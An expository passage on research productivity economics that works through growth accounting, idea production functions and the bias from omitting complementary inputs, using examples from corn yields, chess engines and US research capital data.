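# Attributing measured progress to research rather than to complementary inputs

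## What it means to credit progress to research

Research productivity is the amount of progress that a given amount of research produces. Economists estimate it by dividing a measure of progress, such as the growth of crop yields or of the number of transistors on a chip, by a measure of research effort, usually the number of researchers or the amount of money spent. This ratio is meaningful only if the research produced the progress, and in most fields other things were changing at the same time.

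American corn shows the trouble well. In the 1930s an average acre gave about 24 bushels, according to a National Corn Growers Association figure in RFD-TV's *Growth in corn yields has boosted production without additional land*. The 2025 harvest set a record of 186.5 bushels, as RFD-TV's *Record Corn Crop Leads Mixed 2025 U.S. Production* reported. The US Department of Agriculture's November estimate for 2026 is lower, at 179.6, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026). (Nobody lost any ideas between those two harvests, so yields plainly move for reasons other than research.)

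Plant breeders were improving the seed for most of this time. But from the mid-1950s farmers also adopted nitrogen fertilizer, chemical pesticides and machinery, and the yearly gain more than doubled, to about 1.9 bushels per acre, according to Purdue Extension. Estimates of how much breeding contributes to yield gains vary widely. The USDA Economic Research Service, summarizing older studies of corn, soybeans and wheat, put the genetic share at half or more. For Europe, *Physiological adaptive traits are a potential allele reservoir for maize genetic progress* reports a genetic gain equal to 75% of the increase on farms. In *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains*, Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues (2022) put the genetic share at 13% for irrigated fields in Nebraska between 2005 and 2018. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different places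 and decades, but they also rest on different ways of dividing the credit.

### Growth accounting and the residual

The Nebraska figure comes from subtraction. Yields there rose by about 186 kilograms per hectare each year. Rizzo and colleagues used a crop model to estimate that the changing climate alone would have raised them by 89 kilograms. They then estimated that changes in farm practice, chiefly more nitrogen and denser planting, added 73. They credited the remaining 24 to breeding, and acknowledge that any error in the climate or farm-practice estimates also affects this number.

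Economists call this procedure growth accounting, and it goes back to Robert Solow's 1957 paper on the US economy. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital (machines and buildings) by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income. Under standard assumptions, each input's share of income measures how strongly output responds to it. Capital then accounts for a third of 4%, or 1.33 points of growth, and labour for two thirds of 1%, or 0.67. Economists call the remaining point, the residual, total factor productivity (TFP) and commonly read it as technological progress. Jones (2002) computed American productivity this way in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*.

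The residual holds everything the accountant did not list, including mistakes. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that nobody observes TFP directly, so its size depends on the model. Adding a term for badly allocated resources, for instance, leaves less growth for ideas to explain. The residual's label also depends on what the researchers measured first. It was labelled breeding in Nebraska, but farm management in *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments*, a study of European wheat that used variety trials to measure the genetic part.

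A deeper problem with adding up shares is that the effect of one cause can depend on another. In an invented example, old seed without fertilizer yields 40 bushels. Fertilizer alone raises the yield to 60, new seed alone raises it to 50, and the two together raise it to 100. Of the 60 extra bushels, the new seed gets credit for 10 if we add it first and 40 if we add it last, and both calculations are correct.

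Something similar happened with corn. A specialist in Farm Progress' *What has spurred rocketing corn yields?* recalls that some of the single-cross hybrids responded very strongly to nitrogen, and breeders could select for those. The same question applies to planting density. Rizzo and colleagues count denser planting as farm practice, but concede that modern hybrids may owe their performance in a crowded field to their genes. The size of the overlap has to be determined case by case. In the European trials, the genetic gain was about the same at seven plants per square metre as at nine, which surprised the researchers.

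### The idea production function

Growth accounting isolates progress and leaves open how research produces it. For that, economists use an idea production function, an equation relating the growth of technology to research inputs. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe their project as Solow's accounting applied to the production of ideas. The general form is

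growth of A = Γ · S^λ · A^(−β)

where

- A is the level of technology, and its growth is a percentage per year;
- S is the combined research input, meaning researchers together with their equipment;
- λ (lambda) measures how growth responds to more research at one moment: at λ = 1, twice the research gives twice the growth, and below 1 it gives less, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work;
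- β (beta) measures how much harder further growth becomes as A rises: at β = 1, a doubling of A halves the growth that the same research effort achieves;
- Γ (capital gamma) is a scale factor that stands for everything else affecting how well research works.

An "idea" here is defined as a percentage improvement, so a new variety that adds one bushel is a bigger idea when the field yields 25 bushels than when it yields 180. Bloom and colleagues admit that this is a convention, and that a more accurate title for their paper would have been about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

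The interpretation of β depends on how the equation is written. Jones writes it for the absolute amount of new technology, which depends on past discoveries through A^φ. Dividing by A gives the form above, with β = 1 − φ. If φ is 0.5, past discoveries help today's researchers add more technology in absolute terms as A rises. But β is also 0.5, so steady percentage growth keeps getting harder.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main estimates, partly because they measure research by spending, which already gives less weight to less talented researchers, since they earn less. They also observe that the literature has no agreed value for λ. A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which would put λ well below 1.

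### Researchers and their equipment

S has to combine people with things. Call research labour L and research capital K, the latter covering equipment, buildings and computing power. The simplest combination is the Cobb-Douglas form:

S = K^κ · L^(1−κ)

The exponent κ (kappa) is the capital share. One per cent more equipment raises S by about κ per cent. With κ = 0.3, a laboratory that doubles its equipment and keeps the same staff raises its research input by about 23 per cent.

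Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular degree of replaceability between people and equipment. The constant-elasticity form lets it vary:

S = [κ · K^ρ + (1−κ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. It measures how far a laboratory shifts from people to equipment when equipment becomes cheaper relative to people.

When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, like electron microscopes and the trained operators needed to run them. If microscopes get cheaper, the laboratory buys a few more but soon runs out of operators, and microscopes take a smaller share of its budget than before. At σ = 1, the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. A genetics laboratory fits this case if it runs twice as many samples when the price of sequencing halves, which leaves its budget split between staff and sequencing unchanged. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes,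 like technicians and the pipetting robots that do the same work. As robots get cheaper, the laboratory moves its money from technicians to robots.

These differences become large when one input grows much faster than the other. If we start with one unit of each and κ = 0.5, then multiply the equipment by 100 without hiring anyone, S rises about thirtyfold when σ = 2 and tenfold when σ = 1. When σ = 0.5, S does not quite double, and no amount of extra equipment would raise it above two.

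### Research productivity and the returns to research

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth of A divided by the number of researchers. Often they have only spending data, so they divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers and call the result the effective number of researchers.

Laboratories buy equipment as well as hiring people, so this needs a defence. Theirs runs as follows. Suppose new technology comes from research spending R of any kind, so that the yearly addition to A is α · R, with α a constant. Divide by A, then multiply and divide by the wage w:

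growth of A = (α · w / A) · (R / w)

In the long run wages rise in step with A, so the first bracket, which is research productivity, stays constant. R/w is the effective number of researchers. Dividing growth by R alone would make research productivity appear to fall even in an economy where a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady growth for ever. R/w is therefore a sound basis for testing whether research productivity is constant, but it does not separate the contribution of people from that of equipment, since a budget of 100 wages may pay for 100 theorists or for 40 astronomers and a telescope. Separating the two requires a measure of K, and idea TFP is the part of idea growth that remains after allowing for both K and L.

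A second quantity matters more for the long run. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. To see why this ratio matters, ask when the growth of A can hold steady. The term S^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of S, and A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of A. With Γ constant, the two cancel only when

λ · (growth of S) = β · (growth of A)

and therefore

growth of A = r · (growth of S)

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 2, so that r = 0.5, and research input S grows by 4% a year. Growth in technology, A, then settles at 2% a year. If A were growing at 3%, A^(−β) would shrink by 6% a year while S grew by only 4%, so growth in A would fall back towards 2%. Equivalently, if research input were 1% higher in every year of a long period, A would end up about r per cent higher.

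r differs from research productivity, which is progress per unit of research, though the two are easy to confuse. In the example, growth is steady while S rises by 4% a year, so research productivity falls by 4% a year. In a field with β = 0.2, r is 5 and the same growth in research yields 20% progress a year, but research productivity still falls by 4% a year. On a steady path, the rate of decline depends only on how fast research is growing, so two fields with very different returns can show the same decline.

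This assumes that Γ is constant. If something outside S makes research steadily more effective, Γ rises, and ignoring that rise means crediting the extra growth to S.

### Where a complementary input enters

Inputs other than researchers' work can raise measured progress by two routes, and they call for different corrections.

Fertilizer affects measured progress by the first route, on the output side. Between 2005 and 2018 the Nebraska farmers increased their nitrogen use from 187 to 220 kilograms per hectare, and Rizzo and colleagues estimate that this added 50 kilograms of grain per hectare each year. The farmers were buying more of a product they already used, which raised yields without a new idea and so without raising A, properly speaking. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that farm yields depend on the choice of inputs as well as on random shocks. They smooth the yield series, which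 removes most of the effect of bad weather but cannot remove the effect of a steady increase in fertilizer use.

A microscope, by contrast, is an input to research rather than to growing corn. It helps a biologist make discoveries she would otherwise have missed, and A really does rise as a result. Erdil and colleagues give the example of software, where the computing power that developers use for experiments contributes to progress alongside the developers themselves. In such cases the index is sound, but S needs correcting if it counts only people.

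A rough way to tell complementary inputs from research inputs is to imagine that all research stops tomorrow. Farmers could still raise yields by spreading more fertilizer, but extra microscopes would sit idle. The same good can be either kind of input, depending on how it is used. Nitrogen on a commercial field raises the index directly, but nitrogen on a breeder's trial plot is research equipment, because the breeder uses it to learn which hybrids respond to it.

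### Inputs that embody earlier research

Synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, so far counted as something other than research, exists because German chemists developed the Haber-Bosch process in the early twentieth century to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Tractors and pesticides also came from the work of engineers and chemists. An estimate of what plant breeders achieved should treat all of these as complementary inputs, but an estimate of what agricultural science as a whole achieved should count at least part of their effect as a return to research, and include the chemists' and engineers' work in that research.

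Research deserves credit for only part of the extra grain that comes from using more fertilizer. It deserves some of the credit when farmers use more because a better ammonia plant has made fertilizer cheaper, but none when they use more because the price of corn has gone up.

The crop estimates of Bloom and colleagues show how much the measured growth of research can depend on which work is counted. Their narrow measure covers breeding and genetic modification, and their wider one adds crop protection, including work on herbicides and pesticides. A new pesticide is therefore an outside input under the narrow measure and a result of the counted research under the wider one. For corn, effective research between 1969 and 2009 grew 23-fold on the narrow measure and about fivefold on the wider one. Erdil and colleagues describe the same choice for chess programs, where one might count only the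 people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count tends to grow much faster because it starts from so few people.

Ideas from outside the chosen boundary threaten some conclusions more than others. Bloom and colleagues argue that such spillovers would make research look more productive than it was, so they cannot explain a measured decline in research productivity unless they were larger at the start of the period than at the end.

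The same question arises for the whole economy, with capital in place of fertilizer. In a hypothetical economy, the workforce is constant, technology, output and the stock of machines all grow by 2% a year, and capital earns a third of income. Solow's accounting credits machines with 0.67 percentage points of the growth and leaves 1.33 for the residual. Jones rearranges the equation so that capital gets credit only when it grows faster than output. Here they grow at the same rate, so ideas get credit for the whole 2%. The reasoning is that firms bought the extra machines only because better technology had made the economy richer. Solow's version measures each input's direct contribution, while Jones's also counts the effect of ideas on how much capital people accumulate. It would be hard to call either one the true figure.

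Sometimes there is no workable boundary around the research that contributed to an improvement. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, for which the economist William Nordhaus had built a long historical series. They explain, in a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, that light became cheaper through work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. They left light out because they did not know how to build a research series that would capture all of this work.

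## How leaving out an input biases the estimate

Most studies go ahead with an incomplete count of research, which Bloom and colleagues did not do for the price of light. The missing part is usually equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, observe that most growth models with a research sector treat researchers' labour as the only input. The size and direction of the resulting bias depend on how the economist uses the count.

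g_A, g_K and g_L are the yearly growth rates of technology, research capital and research labour. The rates are continuously compounded, so we can add and subtract them exactly. For now, we assume that research input takes the Cobb-Douglas form.

### Output per researcher

The simplest estimate is research productivity itself, or output per researcher, g_A / L. With λ = 1, the idea production function is

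g_A = Γ · A^(−β) · K^κ · L^(1−κ)

Idea TFP is here Γ · A^(−β). Dividing g_A by L alone leaves some of the capital in the answer:

g_A / L = idea TFP · (K / L)^κ

In growth rates, this becomes

growth of output per researcher = growth of idea TFP + κ · (g_K − g_L)

The last term is the gain from giving each researcher more equipment. Suppose equipment grows by 6% a year and staff by 2%, with κ = 0.3, and output per researcher falls by 1% a year. The extra equipment adds 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 1.2 percentage points a year, so idea TFP must be falling by 2.2% a year. Over thirty years, output per researcher would drop by about a quarter and idea TFP by almost half.

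So when capital outgrows labour, the labour-only series understates the fall in idea TFP. It is easy to get this the wrong way round. Growiec and colleagues write that, if the Cobb-Douglas form is correct, leaving out capital would wrongly put the gap between the growth of research labour and that of its output down to falling idea TFP. That is true if equipment has grown more slowly than staff. But in their own US data research capital grew faster, and counting a fast-growing input makes the total input larger, so the same output implies a steeper fall. (They still conclude that idea TFP has not been falling, but they get there by measuring output in patents and by letting the productivity of each input change separately.)

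The size of the correction depends on κ, and economists use very different values for it. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) reports that equipment and software make up roughly 4% of direct research spending at US academic institutions, and about 15% in physics. Growiec and colleagues start from one third, a typical figure for capital's share of income in the whole economy. If equipment grows 4 points faster than staff, the correction is 0.16 points a year at the lowest of these values and 1.33 at the highest.

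The problem remains if the head count is replaced with effective researchers, meaning research spending divided by the wage. A cost-minimizing laboratory with Cobb-Douglas technology spends a fixed fraction κ of its budget on equipment and the rest on people, so its spending divided by the wage grows exactly as fast as its staff. If computers become cheaper and the laboratory gets ten times the computing for the same money, its effective number of researchers stays the same.

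Diminishing returns push the other way. When λ is below 1, and idea TFP means g_A divided by S^λ, the formula becomes

growth of output per researcher = growth of idea TFP + λκ · (g_K − g_L) − (1 − λ) · g_L

The new term is the loss from duplicated work. With the same 6%, 2% and κ = 0.3, but λ = 0.5, output per researcher would fall by 0.4% a year even if idea TFP were constant. The direction of the bias is therefore certain only when λ is close to 1 or the staff is growing slowly.

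### Regressing progress on labour alone

With data from enough years or laboratories, an economist can estimate the exponents instead of assuming them. In logarithms the idea production function is a straight line:

log g_A = log Γ − β · log A + λκ · log K + λ(1−κ) · log L

Now suppose she has no data on K and runs the regression without it. Let δ (delta) be the slope of log capital on log labour: at a given level of A, research capital tends to be δ% higher when research labour is 1% higher. An extra 1% of labour then comes with λ(1−κ)% more growth from the people themselves and a further λκδ% from the equipment that tends to accompany them. She can't tell these apart, and with enough data her coefficient on labour tends to

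λ(1−κ) + λκδ

If δ = 1, equipment has always grown in step with staff, and the regression coefficient is λ. This is the correct effect of scaling up the whole laboratory, but it overstates the effect of hiring researchers without giving them new equipment, which is λ(1−κ). With λ = 0.6 and κ = 0.5, doubling the staff alone raises progress by about 23%, but someone who based a hiring plan on the regression would expect about 52%, which is the effect of doubling staff and equipment together.

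If δ is above 1, the coefficient is too high for either purpose. In this example, it is 1.2 at δ = 3, so the economist would conclude that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. The regression gives the effect of researchers alone only when capital has moved independently of labour (δ = 0).

β suffers too. For a given number of researchers, capital may be η% (eta) higher when A is 1% higher, perhaps because successful fields can afford more of it. The estimate of β then tends to β − λκη. New equipment has been offsetting part of the growing difficulty of research, and the regression picks up only the part that remains. Since r = λ/β, a coefficient on labour that is too high and a β that is too low both inflate r.

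Even with data on K, a regression can't reliably separate its effect from those of the other variables, because research labour, research capital and technology all tend to rise smoothly together. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb: when two variables are correlated, the effective sample size for estimating their separate effects is only (1 − correlation²) times the nominal size. In the US data of Bloom and colleagues, the correlation between TFP and research input is 0.974, so 67 years of observations are equivalent to about three for separating λ from β. By the same rule, if staff and equipment had a correlation of 0.99, fifty years of data would be equivalent to about one. The correlation affects estimates of the ratio r less than estimates of its components.

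A missing input may not show up as a poor fit. Erdil and colleagues considered letting the data choose the best measure of research input, but thought this far too optimistic in many practical cases, because often none of the candidate measures fits significantly better than the assumption that research has no effect.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Often there isn't enough data for a regression, only an average growth rate for each series. On a steady path, r equals g_A divided by the growth rate of S, so dividing the average rates gives a quick estimate.

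Take an invented field in which research labour grows by 20% a year, research capital by 60% and technology by 60%, with κ = 0.5. Someone who counts only researchers gets

r = 60 / 20 = 3

Research input as a whole, however, grows by 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40% a year, so for both inputs together

r = 60 / 40 = 1.5

Labour has a weight of 1 − κ in the combined input. With capital held fixed, the long-run return to labour is therefore

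(1 − κ) · r = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

Employing 1% more researchers indefinitely, with the same equipment, would eventually raise the level of technology by 0.75%. The labour-only calculation gives a figure four times as large.

The general relation is

labour-only r = r · [1 + κ · (g_K / g_L − 1)]

so the labour-only figure is too high when capital outgrows labour and too low when labour outgrows capital. A study that counts only equipment makes the opposite mistake. In the invented field it would get 60/60 = 1, because it leaves out the slower-growing input.

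It can matter a great deal whether r is above or below 1. Erdil and colleagues note that r = 1 is the cutoff for hyperbolic growth, meaning growth that keeps accelerating, in models where technology feeds back into research. Suppose better technology increases research input in the same proportion, as it might if software did the work of improving software. Then each 1% rise in A raises S^λ by λ% and lowers A^(−β) by β%, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

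In the invented field, growth would therefore accelerate if technology multiplied both researchers and equipment. If it multiplied only the researchers, the relevant figure would be the return to labour alone, 0.75, and growth would slow. Someone using the labour-only figure of 3 would expect acceleration in either case. The result also depends on κ. If κ were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the return to labour alone would be exactly 1, and if κ were 0.3, it would be about 1.3.

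Dividing growth rates can go badly wrong even with a good measure of input, because a field may not be on its steady path. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, and took the number of tests its developers ran each day as the research input. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives r ≈ 2.4. When they fitted the idea production function to the whole history by maximum likelihood, they got about 0.8. They show that the shortcut is most reliable when λ is large, and for Stockfish they estimated λ at only 0.39. (A count of tests is arguably closer to a measure of equipment than of people, so this study may have an omitted input of its own.)

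### When part of the progress has another source

So far the index of progress has been sound and the count of inputs incomplete. With fertilizer the trouble is in the index. Let g_M be the growth of the measured index and s the share of it that comes from something other than research, so that

g_A = (1 − s) · g_M

If s is constant, measured research productivity, g_M / L, is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − s) in every year. Its level is wrong, but the factor never changes, so the trend is right. The returns to research have to come down in proportion:

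true r = (1 − s) · measured r

For instance, suppose yields rise by 2% a year while research input rises by 5%, so measured r is 0.4. If we learned that fertilizer always produced half the gain, we would cut r to 0.2. But research productivity falls by 5% a year whether we count the full 2% or only the half that came from research. A study can therefore be right that ideas are getting harder to find and still overstate the long-run effect of research by a factor of two.

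If the omitted input's share of measured progress changes over time, the estimated trend in research productivity is also biased. For example, a fixed number of breeders might add 1% to yields every year, while farmers' adoption of fertilizer adds another 1% in the early decades. Once all the farmers have adopted fertilizer, that extra gain stops. Measured progress and measured research productivity both halve, even though the breeders add as much as before. A rising contribution from fertilizer would likewise hide a real decline in research productivity.

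An input can add the same number of percentage points to growth every year and still account for a changing share of it. If breeding's contribution falls from 3% a year to 1% while fertilizer adds 1% throughout, measured growth falls from 4% to 2%. Research productivity has fallen by two thirds, but the index shows a fall of one half. The measured trend is right only if the ratio between the two contributions stays constant, and farmers and breeders have no reason to keep it constant.

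Total factor productivity (TFP) has the same weakness as crop yields. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi that about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from market share moving to firms with high markups. If similar reallocation had produced half of TFP growth in every earlier period, the returns to research for the US economy would be half the usual estimate, but the measured decline in research productivity would be unchanged. If little of this reallocation happened before 1997, research productivity fell more steeply than measured.

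### When people and equipment are complements

The Cobb-Douglas form gives labour the same weight, 1 − κ, however much equipment there is. With the constant-elasticity form, the weight changes as the mix of inputs does. The percentage rise in research input from 1% more labour is

(1−κ) · L^ρ / [κ · K^ρ + (1−κ) · L^ρ]

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so this weight shrinks as L grows relative to K. For σ = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, it simplifies to K / (K + L). If we measure both inputs so that they start at one unit, a 1% increase in researchers initially adds 0.5% to research input. Once there are ten units of labour for each unit of capital, the same 1% increase adds only 0.09%.

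This makes it risky to extrapolate. Suppose that during the years of a study staff and equipment both grew tenfold, always in step. Research input also grew tenfold, and it would have done so at any value of σ. An economist could fit those years perfectly without learning anything about σ. But if the laboratories then took on ten times as many researchers and bought no equipment, the result would depend on it heavily:

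| σ | Research input after a tenfold rise in labour alone | Most that extra labour could ever achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.3 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

These figures assume κ = 0.5. The third row is close to Growiec and colleagues' estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 for US research. At that value, there is a limit to what extra researchers can achieve alone, but it is some way off.

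Complementarity also undermines the figure of 1.5 in the invented field, where capital was outgrowing labour by 40 points a year. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs started with equal weights, capital's weight would fall from 0.5 to about 0.12 within five years. The growth of research input would drop from 40% a year to about 25%, and eventually to 20%, the growth rate of labour. A labour-only count would then give the right growth rate for research input as a whole, because equipment would be so plentiful that adding more would make little difference.

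### Why time series alone cannot reveal σ

It is hard to estimate σ, which measures how easily equipment replaces people, from how laboratories have changed their spending as equipment became more plentiful, because a microscope or an hour of a scientist's time may also have become more useful over the years. Let B_K and B_L be the productivity of a unit of capital and a unit of labour, so that the effective research inputs are B_K · K and B_L · L.

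If laboratories buy each input up to the point where a further dollar on either would achieve the same, their spending follows a simple rule. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012), in *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation*, give it for the economy as a whole, and the algebra carries over to research:

spending on K / spending on L = κ/(1−κ) · [(B_K · K) / (B_L · L)]^((σ−1)/σ)

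In growth rates,

growth of the spending ratio = (σ−1)/σ · (g_K − g_L + b)

where b is the growth of B_K minus the growth of B_L. An economist can observe the spending ratio, g_K and g_L. She cannot observe σ or b, and she has one equation for the two of them.

Suppose equipment grows 10 points a year faster than staff, and the ratio of equipment spending to staff spending falls by 2% a year. These figures are consistent with σ = 0.5 if the productivity of equipment relative to that of labour falls by 8% a year, with σ = 0.8 if it falls by 2%, and with σ = 2 if it falls by 14%. If σ = 2, people and equipment are substitutes, and the advice to someone about to hire researchers would be quite different.

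Data on output don't resolve this, because they add a third unknown along with a second equation. We now need the growth of B_K and B_L separately, not just the difference between them. More generally, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) showed in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that for any record of outputs, inputs and prices in a single economy, another production function with a different σ at the observed points would have generated the same record. Economists often call this the Diamond-McFadden impossibility theorem. Research is, if anything, a harder case than ordinary production, since λ and β are also unknown and nobody observes S directly.

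The theorem applies only if we assume nothing about how B_K and B_L change, so researchers usually avoid it by adding an assumption, such as that each grows at a constant rate. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) tested this approach on simulated data. They found conditions under which it can recover both σ and the productivity trends, chiefly by estimating the production function together with the equations for what firms pay for each input. Growiec and colleagues apply a version of this method to research.

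The method is only as reliable as its assumption about technical progress. The most common assumption is that progress favours neither input, which means b = 0. León-Ledesma and colleagues showed in a 2012 paper that this tends to push the estimate of σ towards 1. When spending shares are roughly stable and capital is outgrowing labour, the equation above can balance with b = 0 only if σ is close to 1. An economist who assumes neutral progress may therefore find support for Cobb-Douglas that comes largely from that assumption.

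The joint method can also work less well on real data than on simulated data. In *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, Stewart and Li applied it to Canadian business between 1961 and 2012, using accounts that looked ideal for the purpose. They found several combinations of σ and productivity trends that were each a local best fit, and could not convincingly distinguish the separate effects. In their view, the Canadian results illustrate the impossibility theorem rather than overcome it.

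A change in prices unrelated to the productivity trends would help, as Oberfield and Raval point out. If a government put a tariff on imported microscopes, for instance, we could see how far laboratories shifted from microscopes to people without guessing what had happened to b. Such events are rare, and a national time series seldom contains enough of them.

### Equipment that follows success

Even when K is recorded completely and accurately, laboratories' reasons for buying equipment can bias the estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that capital, unlike the supply of scientists, can readily expand when it becomes more productive. If money goes to fields where discoveries are coming quickly for some other reason, equipment and progress will rise together and a regression will exaggerate the equipment's effect. If laboratories instead buy more equipment because the easy discoveries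 have run out, the regression will understate that effect.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their chess study and say it could bias their result in either direction. The standard solution is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of research input. They looked for one but found none that was both plausible and well measured.

Some cases come closer to an experiment. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Christian Helmers and Henry Overman on the Diamond Light Source, a British synchrotron (a machine that produces intense X-rays for studying materials). After it opened, nearby scientists published more relative to British scientists elsewhere. This is decent evidence that research capital matters, but we can't infer κ or σ for a whole field from the effect of one very large machine on the scientists near it.

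The reason equipment grew can change which of the three answers for the invented field is right. Equipment and technology both grew by 60% a year. Suppose equipment grew because technology did, with each 1% improvement in technology bringing in 1% more equipment. Then 1% more researchers raise technology by 0.75% directly. That brings in 0.75% more equipment, which raises technology by another 0.56%, and so on. In total, technology rises by 0.75% / (1 − 0.75) = 3%.

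So the labour-only figure would be the full long-run effect of hiring researchers in a field where results bring in more equipment. If equipment had instead become plentiful because another industry learned to make it cheaply, extra researchers would bring in none of it, and their effect would be 0.75. The growth rates are the same in both cases.

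## The US economy: researchers and research capital since the 1960s

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues again measure research by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Their full justification uses a small model of an economy. Growth theorists call it a "lab equipment" model because research in it uses up goods as well as people's time.

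### The lab equipment model

The model economy produces a single good. People can consume it, install it as machinery or use it up in research:

Y = C + I + R

Y is total output, C is consumption, I is investment in machinery and R is research. A workforce N and a stock of machinery M produce the output, with technology A making the workers more productive:

Y = M^θ · (A · N)^(1−θ)

Here θ (theta) measures how strongly output responds to machinery. As before, research adds α · R to A each year.

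Bloom and colleagues first rearrange the production function so that machinery appears only as a ratio to output:

Y = (M/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) · A · N

If research takes a share s of output, R is s · Y. Substituting this into α · R and dividing by A gives

growth of A = α · (M/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) · s · N

A no longer appears on the right-hand side. M/Y approaches a constant in the long run, so an economy with a fixed workforce that always spends 3% of its output on research keeps growing at the same rate.

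The wage comes in last. Workers as a group receive a constant fraction c of output, so w = c · Y/N, and research spending divided by the wage is

R/w = s · N / c

This is s · N again, apart from a constant. If R/w rises for decades and growth does not, the model is wrong, and a fixed population can't sustain growth the way the model implies.

The hypothesis of constant research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues reject, already allows researchers' equipment to grow in step with the economy. In the notation of the idea production function, the model has λ = 1 and β = 1, so doubling technology halves the growth that a given quantity of goods produces. Growth holds steady only because a richer economy provides more goods per researcher.

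### The 41-fold decline

They measured research output as the average growth of TFP in each decade. They measured research input as investment in intellectual property products, taken from the national accounts, divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Most of this investment is research and development (R&D), but it also includes software, music, books and films.

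Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. The increase in researchers accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. Most of the decline came before the 1980s. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s.

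The choice of wage could distort these figures. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. The earnings series would then understate how much pay has risen for graduates of a given ability, which would exaggerate the growth in effective researchers. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of the wage.

Bloom and colleagues take another objection more seriously. Several growth theorists argued in the late 1990s that a larger economy has more products, so a growing number of researchers may be spread over a growing number of products. Research on each product could then be as productive as ever while the aggregate figures show a collapse in research productivity. This objection is the main reason Bloom and colleagues then studied single products such as corn and computer chips.

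In a one-good economy, a microscope always costs the same number of loaves, so the model cannot show what happens when equipment becomes cheaper. Suppose instead that laboratories combine equipment and people in the Cobb-Douglas form, keep their costs as low as possible, and pay p a year for the use of each unit of equipment. Then

growth of S = growth of R/w + κ · (growth of w − growth of p)

For example, suppose κ is one third, wages rise by 1% a year and the price of equipment falls by 5% a year. A laboratory whose budget keeps up with wages has a constant effective number of researchers, but its real research input grows by 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. If technology grew at a steady rate over those 35 years, research productivity would look constant even though idea TFP had halved (with λ = 1).

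Cheaper equipment therefore cannot explain away the 41-fold decline. It would mean that idea TFP had fallen even further.

### Research capital as a separate input

Growiec and colleagues, who count research capital separately, nevertheless find no lasting decline in idea TFP in US data for 1968–2019.

They measured output by patent applications rather than TFP because TFP changes for many reasons unconnected with research. It also falls in some years, which an idea production function cannot account for because research never produces a negative number of ideas. They measured research labour by using the Current Population Survey, a household survey, to count scientists, engineers, technicians, social scientists, health professionals, and mathematical and computer workers. This loose definition includes dentists, pharmacists and web developers, most of whom do no research.

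The capital series comes from the perpetual inventory method, which adds up past investment and lets it wear out at a fixed rate, here 15% a year:

K this year = 0.85 · K last year + this year's research investment

Growiec and colleagues estimated σ by fitting the production function and the spending equation together, the joint method that León-Ledesma and colleagues recommended. They had no data on how research budgets divide between capital and labour, so they calculated the payments to each from quantities and prices. They took researchers' wages from the survey and set the yearly cost of capital equal to the real interest rate plus 15%.

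As the impossibility theorem implies, they also had to assume something about how the productivity of each input changed. Their results show how much depends on this:

| Assumed path of productivity | Estimated σ |
| --- | --- |
| Both inputs improve at constant rates | 0.74 |
| Labour's growth rate may drift, capital's productivity is fixed | 2.53 |
| Both growth rates may drift | 0.99 |
| Labour improves at a constant rate, capital follows a wave around a trend | 0.79 |
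| The same, with κ estimated instead of set at one third | 0.76 |

Growiec and colleagues prefer the last two, which fit the data much better than the others. In both, the productivity of research labour rises by 1.1% a year. They then combine the two productivity terms into a single measure of idea TFP, which fell until the 1980s, rose until about 2010 and then began to fall again, with no overall trend.

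Growiec and colleagues attribute these swings entirely to the productivity of capital, and note that the long rise coincided with the spread of computers and communications technology through American laboratories. That is plausible, but their estimates let capital's productivity follow a flexible wave over time, which will absorb any long swing in patenting that growth in the inputs can't explain. If firms became more inclined to patent their inventions in the mid-1980s, the estimates would show this as a rise in the productivity of laboratory equipment. They say themselves that such a change may be why patenting outpaced TFP.

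### The claim that research capital became scarce

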